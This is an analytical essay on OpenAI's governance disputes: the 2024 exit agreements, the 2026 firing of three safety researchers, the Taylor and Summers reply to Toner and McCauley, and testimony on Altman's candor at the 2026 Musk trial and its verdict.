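The first test of the new rules came after ten weeks. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign.

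Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he added. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. By signing, he approved those powers, though he may not have read the clauses closely or known how the company used them against departing employees. OpenAI later released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

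Altman's apology did not mention the board or the hotline, and it is unclear whether any director knew of the agreements before Vox did. If his account is true, he did not know of the practice, so the directors could not have learned of it from him. They would have needed to read the exit papers or hear from someone who had. If he did know, they could not rely on him to tell them. Either way, a stronger duty of candor would not have been enough without a second source of information.

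The agreements also threatened to cut off one such source, former employees. People who have just left a company can speak about its chief executive more freely than those who still work for him, but OpenAI was making them choose between speaking and keeping their equity. When OpenAI announced the hotline, it said the line was for employees and contractors and did not mention former staff. Bringing the agreements to light took a reporter and at least one person willing to give up a great deal of money.

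### The three researchers dismissed in 2026

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to human monitoring. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe.

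OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose particular acts, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026).

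The researchers gave three different accounts of what they had heard from the company:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR.
- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
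- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said that he had kept his managers informed and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

These accounts overlap with OpenAI's more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Wang agrees that she opened an email not meant for her, and the two men agree that they talked a good deal with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether they had permission and whether the company used minor breaches as a pretext. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). If so, the researchers' explanations are incomplete, but outsiders cannot tell without the evidence.

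Some directors knew at least part of the background. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Balesni had done his work between companies "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them. None of this shows that a director approved the dismissals or heard of them beforehand. OpenAI did not say in its public statement who had conducted the investigation. The researchers do not mention the hotline in their letter. They addressed it to the safety committee and two other bodies responsible for safety, but they wrote it after they had lost their jobs, so at most they were using the committee to complain afterwards.

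OpenAI's handling of the case resembles the part of Altman's dismissal that WilmerHale criticised. The researchers say they were dismissed suddenly for a vaguely described breach of trust, although OpenAI insists that its inquiry was thorough. A company owes an employee less explanation than a board owes a chief executive it is about to remove in public. But these researchers investigated safety failures, and directors who doubt what management says may need to hear from people like them.

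Critics saw the episode as a warning against letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) pointed out in their opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that in September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. OpenAI replies that it still intends to bring evaluators in. It also gave NPR a memo in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

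The law offers little help to the three. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their own company, but not those who give information to private outsiders. An OpenAI employee who doubts what Altman tells the board is therefore safest using the hotline or writing to a committee. Korbak and colleagues say their former co-workers are now afraid to speak. If they are right, the board has lost some of the information the hotline was meant to provide.

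## Taylor and Summers's reply in The Economist, tested against the evidence

On 26 May 2024, nine days after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves. They stood by their decision to dismiss Altman and described "a toxic culture of lying" and psychologically abusive behaviour, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May.

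### The former directors' case

Toner and McCauley wrote that the board had a duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", as Kachwala reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. They thought events since November were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance, and pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. Business Insider reported that they wanted governments to regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. A reader could accept all of this and still think Altman honest, because the case for regulation does not depend on his character.

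Toner was more specific that week in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Gary Marcus quoted her examples in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those worked. She also said that after she published a research paper, he lied to other directors to push her off the board. The Wall Street Journal reported a milder version of this last example, in which Altman left a director with the misleading impression that another director thought Toner should leave the board.

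Toner said she could not share all her examples. Taylor responded to the podcast with a statement that did not dispute any specific example. He relied on the WilmerHale review and wanted the company to move on.

### What Taylor and Summers claimed

In The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that they did "not accept the claims" of the two former directors about events at OpenAI. They gave several reasons:

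- WilmerHale, an outside firm, had examined the matter and had interviewed both Toner and McCauley.
- The review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman.
- In six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and "consistently collegial" with his managers.
- OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model, GPT-3.5, that had already been available for more than eight months.
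- Toner was revisiting issues that the review had thoroughly examined, when she should be moving forward.

The two sides were closer on regulation. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation and wrote that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to provide it. They cited OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House and the board's new safety committee, on which Altman then sat, as evidence that the company took safety seriously. Both are forms of self-governance, which Toner and McCauley had just argued was not enough. Business Insider reported that Altman had also called himself "super nervous about regulatory overreach", so agreeing that regulation was needed did not settle how much of it OpenAI would accept.

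The point about WilmerHale is true and somewhat persuasive. The lawyers interviewed Toner and McCauley in private, where they could presumably say more than on a podcast, and still concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. But the published summary did not state whether he had misled his directors, and neither did Taylor and Summers in their reply.

### "Necessitated"

WilmerHale found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted the directors to dismiss Altman. Taylor and Summers quoted this finding accurately but introduced it with the broader claim that no safety concern had made replacing Altman necessary. That claim does not follow, because the finding is only about the directors' motives. Directors can dismiss a chief executive they distrust whether the company's safety practices are good or bad.

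The lawyers' conclusion about Altman's conduct supports the claim better. If nothing he did required his removal, then nothing he did about safety required it either. Taylor and Summers could therefore defend the word "necessitated", but only by relying on a finding about his conduct rather than about safety, and only in the sense that the prior board was not obliged to act.

Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, objected that Taylor and Summers were answering a charge nobody had made. The prior board had dismissed Altman over candor, and Toner's complaints on the podcast were about what he told the directors. Marcus also noticed that Taylor and Summers left out the "breakdown in trust" that OpenAI's own summary gave as the cause of the dismissal, a serious omission in an article about why the prior board acted. But Marcus goes too far when he concludes from the phrase that Altman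 must have been at least partly to blame, since trust can also break down because directors are wrong.

Safety was also more relevant than he suggests. One of Toner's examples was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, which is a complaint about both safety and candor. Taylor and Summers did not address it.

### Six months of openness

Taylor and Summers knew firsthand how Altman treated them, and this was relevant to their own decision. A new board has to ask whether it can work with its chief executive now, and six months of frank answers are a reason to think it can.

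The new directors' six months with Altman are a poor guide to how he treated the previous directors. He had just briefly lost his job over his candor, and for part of that time the new directors were overseeing an investigation of him. Almost anyone would be careful in that position. He may also have learned from the experience, in which case both boards could be right about him.

Any director's testimony of this kind is also limited because people seldom know what someone has not told them. A director can confirm that the chief executive answered every question, but not that the answers were complete. The exit agreements, whose use Altman said he had not known about, were a recent example.

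D'Angelo was the only outside director who had overseen Altman both before and after the dismissal. He could have said whether Altman had changed, or had needed to, but he did not sign the article.

Taylor and Summers came closest to answering the charge of a toxic culture when they praised Altman's collegiality, but that praise too describes the period after his return. By the time they replied, Sutskever, who had accused Altman of setting executives against one another, had left the company. Jan Leike, who had led a team on long-term AI risks with Sutskever, had also left and voiced safety concerns after resigning.

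### The launch of ChatGPT

The only specific allegation Taylor and Summers addressed was Toner's story about the ChatGPT launch. They did not deny it, but explained why the launch had seemed unimportant at the time. Altman later conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors, which is consistent with both accounts.

The disagreement is about how much the silence mattered. Taylor and Summers have a point that hindsight makes the ChatGPT launch look bigger than it was, because few people expected a research preview to become one of the most popular products in history. Marcus answers that the earlier version of GPT-3.5 was a tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was a product for the public that imitated human conversation. A board charged with making sure AI benefits humanity might reasonably want to hear about ChatGPT even if it had heard about the earlier version.

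At the 2026 trial, Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", the Khaleej Times reported. If she is right, the prior board did not invent the grievance to justify the dismissal. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her testimony alone should not count for much, but it agrees with Toner's account.

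On its own, the episode was a lapse in courtesy and process that few boards would punish with dismissal, but it matters more if it was typical. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner told the court she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things".

### The case for moving on

By May 2024 Taylor and Summers were better placed than any outsider to decide whether Altman should stay. They had authority over the chief executive, access to the evidence and regular dealings with the people involved, and the outgoing directors had asked them to serve. Taylor and Summers also knew what another dismissal might do to the company. Murati, whose screenshots had supplied much of the case against Altman, later testified that in November 2023 OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She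 had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal.

A board must also be able to settle a question and move on. If directors reconsidered the chief executive's honesty each time a former colleague gave an interview, they would have little time for anything else, and employees would never know who was going to run the company. The accusers had also published little proof. Toner gave her examples without documents, and the one about ChatGPT, which was the easiest to check, was also the easiest to excuse. A fair-minded reader could have sided with Taylor and Summers that week.

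These are good reasons for keeping Altman, but weaker reasons for Toner to stop talking. Toner and McCauley had given their evidence in private, and when they repeated some of it in public, Taylor and Summers referred them to the review's conclusions. Outsiders could see only a summary of those conclusions, whereas a court usually gives a judgment that the losing side can read and criticise. Taylor and Summers did not specifically deny most of Toner's allegations, perhaps because of legal privilege.

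### What the witnesses said in May 2026

Two years later, Musk's lawyers presented testimony from several of the accusers to a jury, mostly in recorded depositions. The lawyers chose these witnesses to damage Altman, but the witnesses testified under oath.

Murati's testimony matters most because it concerns something Altman said to her directly. She testified that he had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

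Sutskever had put this story in his memo without speaking to Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Murati had spoken to Kwon, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). This makes the allegation much stronger than it looked in Sutskever's deposition. It does not quite prove a lie, because Altman could have misunderstood or exaggerated Kwon's advice, and Kwon's own account would help to show what happened. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati said "Not always". She now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she had wanted Altman to keep his job, which makes it hard to dismiss her as an enemy.

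A false assurance to an executive is not in itself a failure of candor towards the board. But according to the news site Local News Matters, Toner testified that Altman had also told the directors that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review, and that OpenAI released it in November 2023 without one. If she and Murati are both right, and Altman knew what Kwon had said, he misled the directors about a safety check shortly before they dismissed him. That would be a specific deception on a matter central to the board's work, and neither OpenAI's summary of the review nor the article by Taylor and Summers mentions it.

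Toner described other gaps. After the release of GPT-4, the directors learned that Microsoft had put out a version without the safety board's approval, and she was concerned that they "did not know about it beforehand". She said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. In October 2023 he asked to talk to her about her research paper, which mentioned criticism of OpenAI because users could get round its safety rules. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company at the time, so he had an ordinary reason to be annoyed that a director had published this, but that does not excuse lying to her colleagues about her, if he did.

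McCauley said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events." "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. The directors had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Her testimony is good evidence of what the prior board believed but weaker evidence of what Altman did, since much of it rested on reports from executives.

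One of the weaker complaints at the trial concerned a proposed deal with the fusion company Helion. Zilis, who considered Altman a friend, said the deal had worried her. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in it, but Local News Matters reported that they had disclosed those interests to the board and did not vote. The deal may have been unwise, but the two men seem to have been as candid about it as they should have been.

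### Altman and Taylor on the stand

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking him whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to a plain yes, according to Quartz (2026). He said he did not think he had misled people in business. When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

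Altman agreed that there had "clearly" been "a breakdown of trust" with the board, and attributed it to misunderstandings and "a big difference of opinion", KTVU reported. *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". When Molo asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", Altman replied that he was "not aware of it in those words". The answer is odd, because the phrase had appeared in The Economist and his own chairman had helped write the response. He may have meant that McCauley was only passing on what senior leaders had told her.

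Molo also raised Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. In court, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. He may not have thought of a share in somebody else's investment as equity, but a senator who heard his answer would not have guessed that he had any stake. Altman's lawyers later accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. Under cross-examination, Altman did not admit that he had deceived his directors, but he did little to answer Murati either.

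Taylor finished his testimony the same morning. He told the court about a formal takeover offer OpenAI had received from a group led by Musk's company xAI, according to DW. The judge's pretrial order prevented him from relying on the WilmerHale review as he had in The Economist.

### Two experts on what a board should accept

Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers on behalf of its mission, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is among their most important duties. He said it was unacceptable for Altman to fail to give the board complete and reliable information. This opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, as did his opinion about the skipped safety review. Schizer had run a large nonprofit for three years but had never testified as an expert. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the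 case, according to The Mendocino Voice.

OpenAI called John Coates, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance. Coates said Schizer was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong, and challenged Schizer's view that OpenAI's nonprofit got a poor bargain in its dealings with Microsoft and its own business, Local News Matters reported. He pointed out that the nonprofit had turned about $60 million into $200 billion.

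That is a strong answer about money, but it does not address Schizer's point about information, because a nonprofit can grow rich under a chief executive who keeps things from its directors. Schizer's standard is fairly uncontroversial, and Taylor and Summers implied something similar when they praised Altman for being forthcoming. The hard part was establishing what Altman had told the directors, which neither professor was in a position to do.

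### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. They decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

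The jurors therefore never had to decide whether they believed Murati, Toner or Altman. They might not have had to even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, depended on what had become of a charity's assets. Whether Altman had been candid with his directors would not have settled either claim.
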